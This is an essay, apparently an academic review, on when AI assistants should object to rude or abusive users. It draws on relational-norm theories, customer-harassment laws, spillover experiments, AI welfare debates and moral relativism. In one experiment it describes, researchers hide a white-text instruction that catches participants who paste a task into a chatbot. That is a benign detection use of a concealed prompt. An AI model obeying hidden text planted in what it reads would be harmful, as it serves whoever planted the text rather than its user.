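A society expects each type of relationship to serve some of these functions and avoid others, more or less strongly. For example, people expect care and hierarchy between a parent and a young child, but transaction and hierarchy between a boss and an employee. A sexual remark that is welcome between romantic partners is therefore objectionable from a boss.

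The model has some empirical support in relationships between humans. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), Reinecke, Earp and colleagues summarise earlier surveys of Americans. Respondents thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships where they expected more hierarchy, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs where they expected more care. These expectations predicted new participants' moral judgements better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. The article proposes similar studies of relationships with AI, including how people judge human behaviour towards AI, but reports no results from them.

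The model helps with the test sentence because the sentence contains both an order and an insult. The order breaks no norm when the user has authority over the system, as with the coding tool. A pupil has no such authority over a tutor, so even "do it again" is a little presumptuous from a pupil. The insult isn't necessary for any of the four functions, but it conflicts most with care, which suggests a lower threshold for objecting on a companion app than in a coding tool.

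A companion AI's supportive role makes some kinds of pushback worse. If it goes cold after one harsh remark, it shows that its support was always conditional, which people don't expect of a friend. Becoming distant is more acceptable in a transactional relationship, where both sides may adjust what they give to what they get. However, a bank's customer pays for the service with money and never agreed to be polite as a further condition of receiving it.

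Earp and colleagues illustrate how a chatbot's role affects whether it is acceptable to disengage, using the example of a user who says they feel lonely and depressed. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply would look like a fault in a wellness app's mental health screener, but it could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser, even if it frustrated the user.

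A nanny may discipline a child, but only within limits that the parents have set. Similarly, a school that deploys an AI tutor could authorise it to correct pupils' language. But when an adult programmer subscribes to a coding tool, nobody has authorised the tool to discipline them.

The model describes what people expect, and its creators are clear that it doesn't show whether those expectations are good. They think all societies need the four functions, but that cultures attach them to relationships differently. In a Chinese farming village, neighbours may look after each other without keeping track of who owes what, whereas neighbours in a city apartment block may owe each other very little. Telling a system to "act like a neighbour" therefore doesn't fully specify its role without information about where the neighbours live.

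### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from how people respond to each other's behaviour rather than from the purposes of relationships. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind. It defines a sanction as any words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, and a convention as a pattern that people repeat because of precedent. It calls a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it among strangers across a large group.

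By this definition, insulting a coding tool violates a norm if people in that setting regularly disapprove of it, even if the software can't be hurt. In an office where everyone swears at the software and nobody minds, it doesn't violate a norm.

In the theory, norms govern how strangers behave, and one person acting alone can't change them. Friends and families, however, develop their own standards through shared history, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. An assistant with a good memory could therefore let a user's own habits override the general norm. Without that memory, it meets every user as a stranger in every new chat, even if the user feels they have known it for years.

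These two theories imply different ways for a developer to work out the norms of a new role. Under the relational model, the developer would ask which functions the role serves and infer the likely norms from them. Leibo and colleagues think that what counts as appropriate is often arbitrary, so the developer would have to watch what people in that setting approve of. The theories may also lead to different judgments of the programmer. If software has no needs, a norm of care doesn't apply to it, and the relational model gives little reason to object. The theory of appropriateness gives a reason if enough people disapprove. Researchers could test this by asking office workers to judge an insult to a tool made in private and the same insult made in front of colleagues known to dislike such language.

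Leibo and colleagues argue against a single standard for all settings. A comedy-writing app can produce curse words, but an app for kindergarten teachers should not. They compare the problem to moderating online communities, where moderators rely on a sense of what the community accepts when they politely ask a disruptive member to stop or ban them from posting. Moderators of a comedy forum and a company's technical support forum would set different limits. Leibo and colleagues think that trying to please every audience produces a "lowest common denominator" system that pleases none, and they would prefer many systems that user communities can customise.

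They acknowledge a weakness in this advice, which is that appropriate behaviour isn't always good behaviour. People once considered the conduct that slavery involved appropriate. If a company's customers routinely abuse its staff and nobody objects, the theory implies that the abuse breaks no norm there, which would be a poor reason for the staff to put up with it.

### When nobody has assigned a role

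A general-purpose assistant may act as a tutor, a coding tool and a fictional character for the same user, sometimes in the same conversation. Earp and colleagues warn that combining roles leaves users unsure which norms the system will follow and which they should follow themselves. It is hard to blame a user who breaks the norms that apply to a tutor while believing they are talking to a tool.

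Uncertainty about the role also makes the evidence weaker. Take the story about the wizard, and suppose the assistant can't tell whether the user is still playing. In this fictional example, 2% of users who send the sentence within a story are really hostile, compared with 60% of those who send it outside one. If s is the probability that the story is still going on, the probability of hostility is

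p = 0.02s + 0.6(1 − s).

When s is 0.8, p is about 0.14, and it rises only to 0.31 when s is 0.5. If the threshold for discouraging is a p of 0.5, the assistant should hold back until s falls below about 0.17, when it is fairly sure the story has ended. It would do better to ask "Are we still in the story?", which would barely inconvenience an innocent user and could settle the matter.

Leibo and colleagues observe that too many current AI systems sound like a corporate customer service representative in every setting. They find this understandable, since the systems do represent corporations, but think it wastes much of their potential. The service role is also a doubtful default for pushback. Service representatives have little authority over customers and a duty to tolerate some anger, so a high threshold for pushback suits them. But the same patience would be useless to users who want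 a frank friend or a strict tutor.

Earp and colleagues suggest giving a system one clear primary role and a few limited secondary ones, such as a tutor that can offer some emotional support without becoming a friend. They also recommend that a system remind users of its role when they try to go beyond it, and that providers regularly survey users about what role they think the system has. If most users of a coding tool treat it as a companion, the provider should stop assuming that it can respond as if it were only a tool.

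Users could also ask for pushback in advance. Earp and colleagues mention letting competent adults ask an AI partner to override them in certain circumstances, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. Similarly, someone who wants to stop snapping at people could ask their assistant to object whenever they snap at it. This would largely settle whether the assistant has standing to object, because the user asked it to, though few of the users who most need correcting are likely to ask.

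### Rules that protect human service workers

Employers whose staff deal with the public have to decide what customer behavior is acceptable, and in Japan and South Korea the law requires them to address abuse by customers.

Tokyo's ordinance against customer harassment, in effect since April 2025, forbids seriously troublesome conduct towards workers that harms their working environment. This includes crimes such as assault and threats, but also abusive language and unjustified, excessive demands. One example in the metropolitan government's guidelines is making a worker kneel on the floor to apologise. The ordinance sets no penalties, and it must be applied without unduly infringing customers' rights, so an ordinary complaint remains legitimate.

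In June 2025, Japan's parliament amended national labour law to require employers to protect their staff from customer harassment. The law sets the threshold at conduct that goes beyond what society accepts, given the nature of the work and other circumstances. The kind of shouting that a nurse in an emergency ward has to expect from frightened relatives may therefore be intolerable in a jewellery shop.

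A manual that Japan's labour ministry published for companies in 2022 describes a sequence of responses: staff should ask a shouting customer to stop, record insults so that the company can check the facts later, and in severe cases ask the customer to leave.

South Korea's occupational safety and health law has required employers to protect customer-facing workers since October 2018. Employers must ask customers not to abuse staff, for example through a notice or a recorded message. If abuse damages a worker's health or seriously threatens to, the employer must take steps such as letting the worker stop or switch tasks. Workers can request these steps, and employers may not punish them for asking.

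A customer who called a bank clerk useless once would probably not reach the threshold for ending service under any of these rules, but one who kept insulting the clerk for an hour might.

All these rules exist to protect workers' health and working conditions. If software has no health to lose, that reason doesn't apply to an AI agent. C2, the harm of letting a violation pass, would then be smaller, so a developer should set the agent's threshold higher than a call centre sets it for employees. A patient AI agent may even protect staff by taking the worst of a customer's anger before a human picks up the case.

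The worker's welfare matters if the conversation may reach a person. An AI agent about to transfer a furious customer to a human colleague has a good reason to ask the customer to calm down first. Whether customers can tell what they are talking to also matters. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, note that companies don't always disclose that their helpdesk is a chatbot. A customer who insults a chatbot, believing it to be a human clerk, has still broken the ordinary norm against insulting clerks.

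### Whether rudeness to a machine breaks a norm

Norms apply less obviously when people know they are talking to a machine. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) asked 24 participants about a person who is rude to a rude robot. Their median ratings of how acceptable, understandable and excusable this was fell near the middle of the scales, and they considered it less than normal. In their own words, 20 of the 24 were generally negative about it, though 12 also called it understandable to some extent.

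Their main reasons were about people. Some thought that rudeness would become a habit. One participant disapproved because "there are still people around to hear the interaction". That objection doesn't apply when someone types to an assistant alone at their desk, as most users do. The sample is tiny. The robot in the question had also been rude, so the participants might have judged an unprovoked insult more harshly.

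If there is a norm against verbally abusing artificial agents, people often break it. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites earlier studies in which verbal abuse made up between 10% and over 40% of what people said to such agents. These figures are old and come from much simpler systems. They also don't settle whether the norm exists, because people can often do something they disapprove of, as many do with littering.

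The norm may be stronger in some countries. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2025) had people in Japan and the United States play economic games in which they could take advantage of a cooperative partner. The Americans exploited artificial partners more than human ones, while the Japanese treated both about equally. The Americans also felt less guilt about exploiting a machine than about exploiting a person, a difference largely absent in Japan.

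If the same is true of insults, a Japanese user who calls a coding tool useless may be breaking a norm that an American user isn't. But taking money from a partner in a game is different from swearing at one, and results from two countries don't establish what people elsewhere think. Earp and colleagues describe a Japanese tradition of "techno-animism", in which technology can have spiritual or lifelike qualities and people have held funerals for robotic companions. This could explain the results, but the games didn't test it, and a general norm against exploiting anyone who cooperates would fit them as well.

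Dunigan Folk and colleagues found that people of East Asian background were more positive about chatbots used for companionship than people of European background were, partly because they were more inclined to see technology as humanlike. This is weaker evidence about rudeness, because someone who enjoys a chatbot's company might treat it more kindly but might also be more disappointed when it fails and say so.

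People may also act as though AI systems want things, such as money, while explicitly denying that the systems do, according to evidence cited in Reinecke and Earp's article. A survey about whether it is wrong to insult software might therefore miss a norm that people follow in practice.

Van der Rijt and colleagues think that treating chatbots with the respect due to persons is a mistake. In their account, this kind of respect is mutual. When I demand that you take your foot off mine, I assume that you can recognise my moral standing and act on it. Everyday courtesies express the same recognition, but current chatbots can't recognise anyone's standing. The paper argues that users who treat a chatbot as an equal fail to respect their own dignity.

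The paper discusses a helpdesk chatbot that asks a customer why they don't try talking to it before asking for a human. On one reading in the paper, the chatbot is insisting on a justification and so claims a status it doesn't have. A chatbot that demanded an apology for being called "useless" would presumably be doing the same. This reading directly challenges the idea of pushback as a form of accountability.

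But the argument doesn't imply that users should be rude. People can be civil to a chatbot without regarding it as an equal, because they want to keep the habit or because a child is listening. An assistant can appeal to those reasons too. If it says "Your daughter may be reading this," it isn't asking for anything on its own behalf, as it would be if it said "you owe me an apology."

### Whether rudeness spreads to people

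Some participants in the robot study feared that rudeness to machines would become a habit, and experiments can test whether it does. The earlier experiments on norm leakage compared people who held different beliefs about their partner. A newer experiment is more relevant to that question because it changed how people spoke to the machine.

In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited 200 people in the United States who supervise others at work. Each used GPT-4o to draft a company's public response to complaints about an unsafe toy, and then to get advice on a related ethical dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned participants to praise the model, express anger at it, blame it or stay neutral when asking for improvements. Blaming meant telling the model it should feel ashamed of its work, which is much like saying "You are useless, do it again".

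Participants then had five minutes to reply, without using AI, to an email from Jamie, a subordinate who had forgotten a testing step before a product release. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious". They excluded the 19 replies that contained the word and analyzed 151 others.

People who had blamed the model wrote harsher emails than people who had praised it. The average rating for negative emotion was 2.21 after blame and 1.38 after praise. For hostility, the averages were 2.08 and 1.21.

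Bernays and colleagues conclude that blaming ChatGPT carries over into how people talk to each other. Their result doesn't quite establish that, because the differences they report are between blame and praise. They report no significant difference between blame and the neutral tone, so praising the model may have made people kinder while blame had little effect. The experiment also doesn't show a reliable effect of anger, which is closer to ordinary swearing than blame is. And each participant wrote only one email, shortly afterwards, so a passing mood would explain the result as well as a new habit would.

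However, Earp and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Burton and Gaskin in which politeness towards digital assistants did not influence politeness towards people. They also cite recent meta-analyses that found no clear link between violence in video games and violence in real life, although many people had feared one.

Studies that only observe users also cannot show that rudeness to machines causes anything. According to the title of the 2018 robot study, people who are verbally uninhibited towards robots tend to be more antisocial in general. If rude users are also rude colleagues, their character may explain both kinds of rudeness. The main strength of the experiment by Bernays and colleagues is that random assignment rules this explanation out.

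Any spillover may depend on the AI's role. The participants criticised a model's work and then, a few minutes later, a subordinate's, which is nearly the same task, so a tone could easily carry over. It might carry over less from a coding tool to a dinner conversation, or from an AI playing a wizard to any real person. If so, C2 is larger for a system in a role that people also fill in the user's life, such as tutor or junior colleague, and the threshold for objecting should be lower there. No experiment has yet compared roles in this way.

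In the same experiment, harshness mostly didn't get better work out of the model. Independent raters used a five-point scale to score how much the public response improved. The average was 2.84 for neutral requests, 3.32 for blame, 3.53 for anger and 3.70 for praise, and the difference between blame and neutral could easily be chance. Anger did help, which counts against the idea that rude users always get worse answers. But praise helped at least as much, and people who praised the model went on to write kinder emails than those who blamed it.

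### Tools and possible welfare

The discussion so far has treated rudeness to machines as a problem for people, if it is one at all, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wants to keep the focus on people. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026), he argues that AI agents should have no more rights or freedoms than his laptop. In his view, current systems imitate inner life because they learned from human writing and because developers deliberately add emotional language, long-term memory and an empathetic personality. He fears that people who believe their AI is suffering will campaign for its rights, and that society will split over the issue. He therefore wants developers to design products that never claim to suffer and that keep reminding users they are not talking to a sentient being.

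He doesn't discuss how such products should respond to abuse, but his position would rule out their saying "That was hurtful" in any role. This would affect companion apps most, since friends usually object because their feelings are hurt. A tutor could still correct a pupil for the pupil's own good.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise morally significant in the near future, and that companies should start preparing now. Anthropic's decision to let some models end abusive chats is a precaution of this kind. Earp and colleagues assume, in line with the more common view, that current systems are not sentient, but they describe the question as still debated.

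If abuse can harm a model, the harm doesn't necessarily depend on what is acceptable in a given role. The coding tool, the bank's agent and the companion may all run on the same model, which would receive the same sentence each time. The customer's good reason for being annoyed would make the remark more excusable but no less harmful. The wizard's line is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether a model that can be harmed by insults would also be harmed by an insult to a character it is playing.

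Suleyman thinks the greater danger is that people will believe in AI suffering that doesn't exist, whereas those who take AI welfare seriously worry that people will ignore suffering that does. Some forms of pushback avoid much of this conflict. For example, an assistant could close an abusive chat with a plain notice that says nothing about feelings. This would partly protect the model if it can be harmed, without giving users a new reason to believe that it can.

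## The argument for thresholds that vary with culture and context

Surveys can show that people in two offices have different norms about insults, but not that an assistant ought to treat the offices differently. Lange and colleagues think it should. They say so briefly and don't set out an argument, but their remarks about norms, responsibility and context suggest one with four premises:

1. Norms of acceptable conduct differ between societies and between settings.
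2. Holding someone to a norm is fair only if the norm applies to them and it is reasonable to expect them to know it.
3. Pushback is itself a social act, and its harshness depends on local metanorms.
4. A single threshold is not neutral, because it applies its designers' norms to everyone.

Therefore, thresholds for pushback should vary with culture and context.

Under the decision rule, culture and context can change either the threshold or how soon the evidence reaches it. The conclusion covers both, because in either case users would see the assistant object to a word in one place and ignore it in another.

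### From "norms differ" to "responses ought to differ"

The first premise is a description and the conclusion is a recommendation, so something has to connect them. What the philosopher Bernard Williams called vulgar relativism cannot do this. It holds that "right" only ever means "right for a given society", and concludes that it is wrong to judge another society's values. *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (Fricker, 2010) recounts his objection that the argument refutes itself, because the "wrong" in its conclusion has to hold for every society. A developer makes the same mistake by reasoning that morality is local and that it is therefore wrong for any assistant, anywhere, to judge users by foreign standards.

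Disagreement isn't a general reason to adapt, either. An assistant shouldn't say that antibiotics cure colds, even in a country where most people believe it. Manners are different, because whether a word is an insult depends largely on how local people use it and take it, whereas their beliefs have no effect on a virus. A developer therefore has good reason to adapt to local conventions, but less reason to adapt where an act hurts people whatever the convention.

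Moral relativists and universalists can both accept that people have different duties in different places. Universalists think that the same basic principles bind everyone, but Harman (1978), himself a relativist, explains in *What Is Moral Relativism?* how one principle can require different actions in different places. People ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, yet both duties may follow from the principle that everyone should drive on the side that law and custom designate. He makes the same point about customs of politeness. A universalist can therefore say that everyone must treat others with respect, and that calling a colleague a dimwit breaches this principle in one office but not in another.

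Harman's own relativism goes further. He thinks two people can be subject to different moral demands even when no deeper demand explains the difference. In his view, a moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or fail to accept it because of ignorance of the facts, poor reasoning or some mental defect. He also thinks two people can accept different demands without either having any of these failings. His example is the demand to avoid needless cruelty to animals. A typical middle-class American accepted this demand but, judging by Richard Brandt's study, a typical Hopi did not.

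This supports cultural thresholds less than one might expect, because Harman's test concerns what the individual accepts. Someone who has thought carefully about their office's rules of politeness and rejects them isn't subject to them, even if their colleagues accept them. Harman also believes that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing, and that the demand not to kill doesn't apply to them. An assistant that followed his view could still refuse to help such a person, since the reason to prevent a murder doesn't depend on what the murderer accepts, but it couldn't properly tell him that he was doing wrong. Harman's earlier paper, *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), fits office norms better, judging by its abstract on PhilPeople, which traces morality to implicit agreements that people in a group reach about their relations with one another.

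The pluralist David Wong takes a position between these two in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He thinks there is more than one true morality, but that not every set of rules counts as one. A morality has to serve certain functions, such as making cooperation possible, and human nature limits how it can do so. A blunt office and a courteous one might both pass, since bluntness makes it easier to report a mistake and courtesy makes it less frightening to have made one. A pluralist then has no reason to call either office's manners mistaken, and good reason to want an assistant to follow the manners of the office it is working in. An office where bullying stopped people from working together would fail, however normal the bullying was. Wong also thinks that an adequate morality must value accommodation, meaning a willingness to stay on good terms with people who hold different moral views.

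A developer therefore doesn't need to know whether morality is universal before letting an assistant adapt to local manners. The three views differ on more serious conduct, where a universalist will often say that the local norm is wrong.

### When adapting is worth the trouble

Eriksson and colleagues found that societies differ less than one might expect, which is the obvious objection to premise 1. This weakens the case for adapting thresholds to culture, though less so for borderline conduct. It doesn't weaken the case for adapting them to context.

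Even a large difference is useful only if the assistant can tell which norms apply. In the earlier invented example, 60% of people who send a certain insult are hostile in group A and 20% are in group B, and discouraging a user who isn't hostile is as bad as failing to discourage one who is. If the groups are the same size, an assistant that lets every first insult pass is wrong about 60% of the senders in A and 20% in B, or 40% on average. One that objects only in A is wrong about 40% in A and 20% in B, or 30% on average.

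Now suppose that the adaptive assistant mistakes a user's group in a proportion m of cases. It then lets the insult pass with some users in A, where 60% are hostile, and objects to some in B, where 80% are innocent. Its average error rate becomes

0.3(1 − m) + 0.7m = 0.3 + 0.4m.

This is more than 40% once m, the share of users the assistant misjudges, exceeds a quarter. Beyond that point, everyone would be better off on average if the assistant let the first insult pass. When the groups are more alike, there is less to gain from adapting. If 55% of senders were hostile in one group and 45% in the other, knowing every sender's group would reduce the error rate only from 50% to 45%. Someone can therefore fully accept premise 1 and still prefer a single lenient policy to adaptation that often misjudges users.

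### Ignorance of a norm

Premise 2 sets two conditions. The first, that the norm must apply to the user, is part of the definition of a violation. The second, about knowledge, matters most for people who are new to a setting or a language.

In *Culture and Responsibility*, Benson (2001) describes and replies to the view of Michele Moody-Adams, who doubts that a culture can leave people unable to know that they are doing wrong. She thinks this apparent inability is often affected ignorance, in which people choose not to know something because knowing it would be inconvenient. For example, free people in ancient Greece benefited from slavery and so had good reason not to examine it. She also argues that individuals are to blame for carrying on their culture's customs, because a culture does nothing by itself and they choose to continue them. Finally, she thinks that using culture as an excuse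 encourages self-deception, because it helps us forget that ordinary, decent people can do terrible things.

In her view, an assistant shouldn't automatically accept "that's just how we talk here". A manager who insults junior staff and says everyone does it has a motive for not asking whether the staff mind.

Benson agrees that people often make cultural excuses too readily, but he thinks some are sound. Aristotle tried to examine the ethics of slavery and still got it wrong, perhaps because an aristocrat saw little evidence of what enslaved people were capable of. Affected ignorance is an even less plausible charge against a man born into slavery who had learned to regard it as a fact of nature. For Benson, the main question is whether it would be fair to expect someone to know better, not whether they strictly could have known. He adds that the excuse is limited, since the enslaved man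 remains responsible for his other moral beliefs and the rest of his conduct.

Benson's test suits an assistant because what we can fairly expect a user to know changes during a conversation. Someone who learned "dimwit" from a sitcom could have looked it up, but had no reason to think they needed to. Once the assistant has said that many people find the word insulting, the user can disagree or explain that their colleagues enjoy it, but can no longer say they didn't know. Explaining the problem briefly, rather than just turning cool, therefore makes a firmer response fairer later.

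Fairness is harder to judge when the user has already missed a chance to learn the rules. Smith (1983) asks whether people who do wrong out of culpable ignorance are to blame for the wrong itself, or only for letting themselves become ignorant. She distinguishes three answers, which treat such ignorance as no excuse, a partial excuse or a full excuse. Suppose a user clicks past an app's rules about language when signing up. If ignorance is no excuse, the assistant may treat this user like one who read the rules. If it is a full excuse, the user's only fault was clicking past a notice, which hardly deserves a reprimand. Treating it as a partial excuse seems right for bad language, because the offence is small and many people skip such notices.

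*Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017), however, argues that ignorance can be culpable even when it is widespread in a culture. It also argues that, contrary to what Smith's question might suggest, this culpability usually doesn't depend on the person having knowingly done something wrong earlier.

These debates are about slavery, sexism and similar wrongs, where people fail to see something morally important. Someone who doesn't know the local manners usually lacks more ordinary knowledge. They know they shouldn't insult their colleagues but don't realize that a particular remark is insulting. Few people benefit from not knowing what a word means, so affected ignorance is less likely here, and an assistant can more easily accept ignorance as an excuse.

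### Wrong acts without blame

A user's culture sometimes accepts an act that is wrong. Suppose a teacher works in a country where caning is legal and routine, and asks an assistant how many strokes to give a pupil for being late. The teacher has broken no norm that the school recognises, but the assistant can still push back without contradicting premise 2, because judging an act wrong is different from blaming the person who does it.

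Williams thought we should withhold moral judgement altogether when another society's outlook isn't a real option for us, a view he called the relativism of distance. An outlook is a real option for a group if they could live by it in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their hold on reality. The lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai, for example, aren't real options for us.

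However, Williams didn't extend this tolerance to societies that exist today. He thought that once two societies have met, they have to negotiate a new "we", and it is too late for either to say that the other's values are right for the people who hold them. So his view gives a developer no reason to leave a living culture's norms unjudged. An assistant that serves people in many societies is itself one of the ways those societies now meet.

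Fricker argues that Williams can't draw the line between outlooks we may judge and those we may not where he wants it. Western liberals couldn't sincerely adopt the outlook of a Yemeni village, and people today couldn't live by Victorian values, yet Williams allows us to judge both. She also sees no reason why our ability to adopt an outlook should determine whether we may judge it. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by an outlook, and argues that his view does allow contemporary societies to assess each other. An assistant could accept either position and still treat caning as wrong.

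Fricker proposes a relativism of blame in place of Williams's view. She argues that blame is inappropriate when someone acts wrongly because their historical or cultural position prevents them from having the relevant moral thought. She imagines a schoolmaster a few decades ago who regularly caned boys, taking no pleasure in it and sincerely believing it was right, as most people then did. What he did was bad, but in her view we shouldn't blame him, because his time had not put him in a position to see it as assault. A purely personal failure to see the wrong is no excuse, so a schoolmaster today who can't see what everyone around him sees is blameworthy. So was any schoolmaster in the past who recognised that caning was brutal and carried on anyway.

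The assistant can therefore decline to set the number of strokes, and explain that caning hurts children and that there are other punishments, without implying that the teacher is cruel. The refusal is justified if the act is wrong, whereas a rebuke would be justified only if the teacher were also at fault. Premise 2 limits pushback that expresses blame, but not pushback that prevents harm or gives someone a reason to reconsider.

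Fricker also describes a response that stops short of blame, which she calls moral-epistemic disappointment. It has a lower threshold than blame. We can blame someone for not taking up a moral idea only if it was already routine where they live, but we can be disappointed in them if the idea was spreading and close to becoming routine. If some of the teacher's colleagues have begun to protest against caning, disappointment may be fair, and the assistant could reasonably mention their objections.

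She admits that no clear rule settles how many dissenting voices are enough, or whether an inner-city gang counts as a culture. The internet makes her condition even harder to apply. A teacher who can consult an AI assistant can also find most of the world's arguments against caning, which the earlier schoolmaster could not. But finding an argument online is different from living among people who take it seriously, and an assistant will often know little about the people around its user.

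### Whether the assistant should care how harsh a rebuke feels

The survey evidence for premise 3 covers how people judge sanctions from other people, not from an AI assistant. If users read an assistant's "please keep it civil" as an impersonal automated notice, human metanorms won't predict how harsh they find it. This possibility weakens the evidence for the premise, but developers still have reason to care about harshness, since they can ask users directly how they take such messages.

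A second objection is that some hurt feelings should count for less. A senior manager may find any correction from a subordinate humiliating because he thinks subordinates have no right to criticise him. If the assistant gave this humiliation full weight in C1, the harm of mistaken pushback, it would correct him less than it corrects anyone else. Harshness does real harm, but a developer may discount the part that comes from the user's contempt for other people. The assistant can still avoid embarrassing him by objecting to the insult in private.

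Whether a rebuke helps also depends on what the user thinks of whoever delivers it. As Fricker explains, Williams thought that blame can work by treating someone as if they already had a reason to behave better. They may then acquire that reason because they want the respect of a person they respect. Without that desire, he thought, blaming them is only a fantasy of changing them. *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame* (Tsai, 2017) also examines how blame's effectiveness depends on people's interest in being respected.

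Many users don't care whether a coding tool respects them. If a rebuke won't affect them, it won't prevent any harm, so the assistant has no reason to give it. Saying "Your colleagues might take that as an insult" is more likely to work, because it appeals to the user's wish to be respected by people they know. When users do care what an assistant thinks of them, blame may be more effective but also more hurtful.

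### Engaging with users and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) contrasted two attitudes we can take towards another person. The participant attitude belongs to ordinary relationships, in which we resent an insult, feel grateful for help and forgive someone who apologises. When we take the objective attitude, we see the person as someone to be managed, cured or trained. Strawson thought that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can at most pretend to reason with them.

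He distinguished two kinds of excuse. If we hear that someone didn't know, or that someone else pushed them, we stop resenting that injury but still treat them as responsible. If we hear that they are only a child, or have a severe mental illness, our ordinary attitudes to them change more generally.

This contrast shows how letting thresholds vary with culture can become condescending. An assistant may let an insult pass because it is friendly in group B, or because a newcomer didn't know what it meant. Both are excuses of the first kind, which leave the user fully responsible. But an assistant that lets the insult pass because people in group B can't be expected to behave better is treating a whole society like children. Both assistants would ignore a joking "dimwit", but only the first would object when someone in group B used the word with real hostility.

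Discouraging users looks like the participant attitude in practice, because it gives them reasons and invites them to reconsider. But it reflects that attitude only if their answers can change how the assistant responds. If the assistant chooses whichever prompt best reduces swearing, and would do the same after a user explains that "we all talk like this", it is managing the user while appearing to reason with them.

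Distancing can be a way of holding a user responsible, though it looks more like management. Strawson thought that we partly withdraw our goodwill from an offender because we still see them as a member of the moral community. A friend who goes quiet after you insult them still holds you responsible for the insult. An assistant's cooler tone could work the same way if the user understood the reason for it and could restore the friendly tone by apologising. If the assistant became neutral without explanation because neutral replies calm people down, it would be managing the user's mood.

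Strawson was describing human attitudes, and it is doubtful that an assistant has any. *The objective stance and the boundary problem* (Bagnoli, 2021) describes the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, as signs that we hold someone responsible and engage with them both emotionally and rationally. An assistant can at least do some of what rational engagement involves, such as giving a reason, taking the user's reply into account and accepting an apology.

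Managing people isn't always insulting, either. Strawson noted that we sometimes view normal adults objectively when setting policy, and that parents have to combine the two attitudes. Developers have to set policy, because they decide in advance how an assistant should treat millions of strangers. The decision rule is such a policy, since it weighs the effects of a response on everyone who might send the same message. Strawson objected to justifying blame by its useful effects alone, which he thought left out something vital. A developer can respect this objection by requiring the assistant to hear a user's explanation before it does anything harsh, even where acting sooner would have better effects on average.

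### House rules

A library in Helsinki can ask visitors from every country to whisper. A company with a global assistant could similarly ban insults and enforce the ban the same way everywhere. The rule wouldn't be neutral, but it could still be fair. Adapting to each culture isn't neutral either, because someone at the company has to decide whose norms count and how to settle disagreements within a group. Never objecting to rudeness would probably impose least on users, and that policy is also uniform.

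House rules are therefore a serious alternative, particularly for specialised products. A homework app for children can reasonably ban swearing in every country where it operates. This is fair only if the operator tells users about the rule in words they understand and users have some choice about accepting it. An employee whose company has bought one assistant for all its staff has less choice than someone who picked a homework app.

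A house rule also doesn't change what a word means. A user in group B who types "dimwit" may break the app's rule without being hostile. The assistant could fairly reply "We don't use that word here", but "that was disrespectful" would accuse the user of something they haven't done. If the rule bans disrespect in general rather than particular words, the assistant still has to judge what counts as disrespect for this user, so the rule doesn't remove the variation the company hoped to avoid.

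Premise 4 is therefore true but proves less than it seems to. Developers have to defend a single threshold on its merits and can't claim that it is neutral.

### Predictability and the conclusion that remains

People also want to know in advance how an assistant will treat them. If it rebukes one user and ignores the same word from another, the rebuked user may suspect discrimination. Auditors would find it harder to check such an assistant for bias, and a hostile user could escape a rebuke by claiming to come from group B.

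Harman's driving example suggests part of the answer. England and France have different rules, but drivers in each country know which side to use, and a compromise between the two rules would make nobody safer. Fairness requires treating like cases alike, but the same word can be a different act in a different setting. Unlike roads, though, a chat between colleagues in Osaka and Glasgow has no borders or signs. Users can predict variation that follows something they can see, such as the role of the app, the operator's stated rules, their own settings or what they have already said, but not variation that follows the assistant's private guess about their nationality.

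The objections weaken the original conclusion that thresholds should vary with culture and context, and limit it to cases where pushback does some good. Before an assistant blames a user, whether by rebuking them or by becoming colder, it should consider what their words mean in that setting and whether it is fair to expect them to know the norm. It should rely mainly on context that the user can see. It should usually use what it knows about the user's culture to question its first interpretation and ask what they meant, rather than to apply a separate national threshold. An operator may still set uniform rules if it announces them, and an assistant may refuse to help with serious harm even when the user is not to blame for asking.

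## Where local norms should not decide

Suppose a user asks how to attack his former fiancée with acid and adds that men where he lives often respond to a broken engagement this way. Even if that is true, an assistant should refuse, as it would anywhere else, because the acid would injure her just as badly whatever local people think of such attacks.

Acts like this belong to a common minimum, a set of violations that an assistant should refuse to help with everywhere. An act is a good candidate if it seriously harms someone who hasn't agreed to it and the harm doesn't depend on local convention. The assistant can still explain its refusal differently to different users and direct them to different helplines.

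The decision rule gives a similar result. Suppose the assistant should refuse when the probability that the user intends an attack is above 0.1%, as might be right for a very dangerous request. If 5% of the people who send a question in one country intend an attack, and 30% do in another, the assistant should refuse in both. Even if a mistaken refusal did three times as much harm in the first country, the threshold there would rise only to about 0.3%, and the assistant should still refuse. Differences of this size could easily change how it should respond to an insult.

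Suppose a user plans to attack a woman. Someone has to judge how bad the attack would be to decide when the AI should push back. A developer who asked only the user's friends, who think she deserves it, would set a far higher threshold for pushback. A common minimum standard prevents local opinion from discounting the harm to her.

### Thin morality and human rights

The political philosopher Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with people marching through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew little about the society they wanted to build, but he understood the signs immediately. The marchers wanted their leaders to stop lying to them and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. Walzer calls what he shared with them thin morality. Thick morality is a particular society's detailed code, including its views about who deserves what and how people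 should treat their parents.

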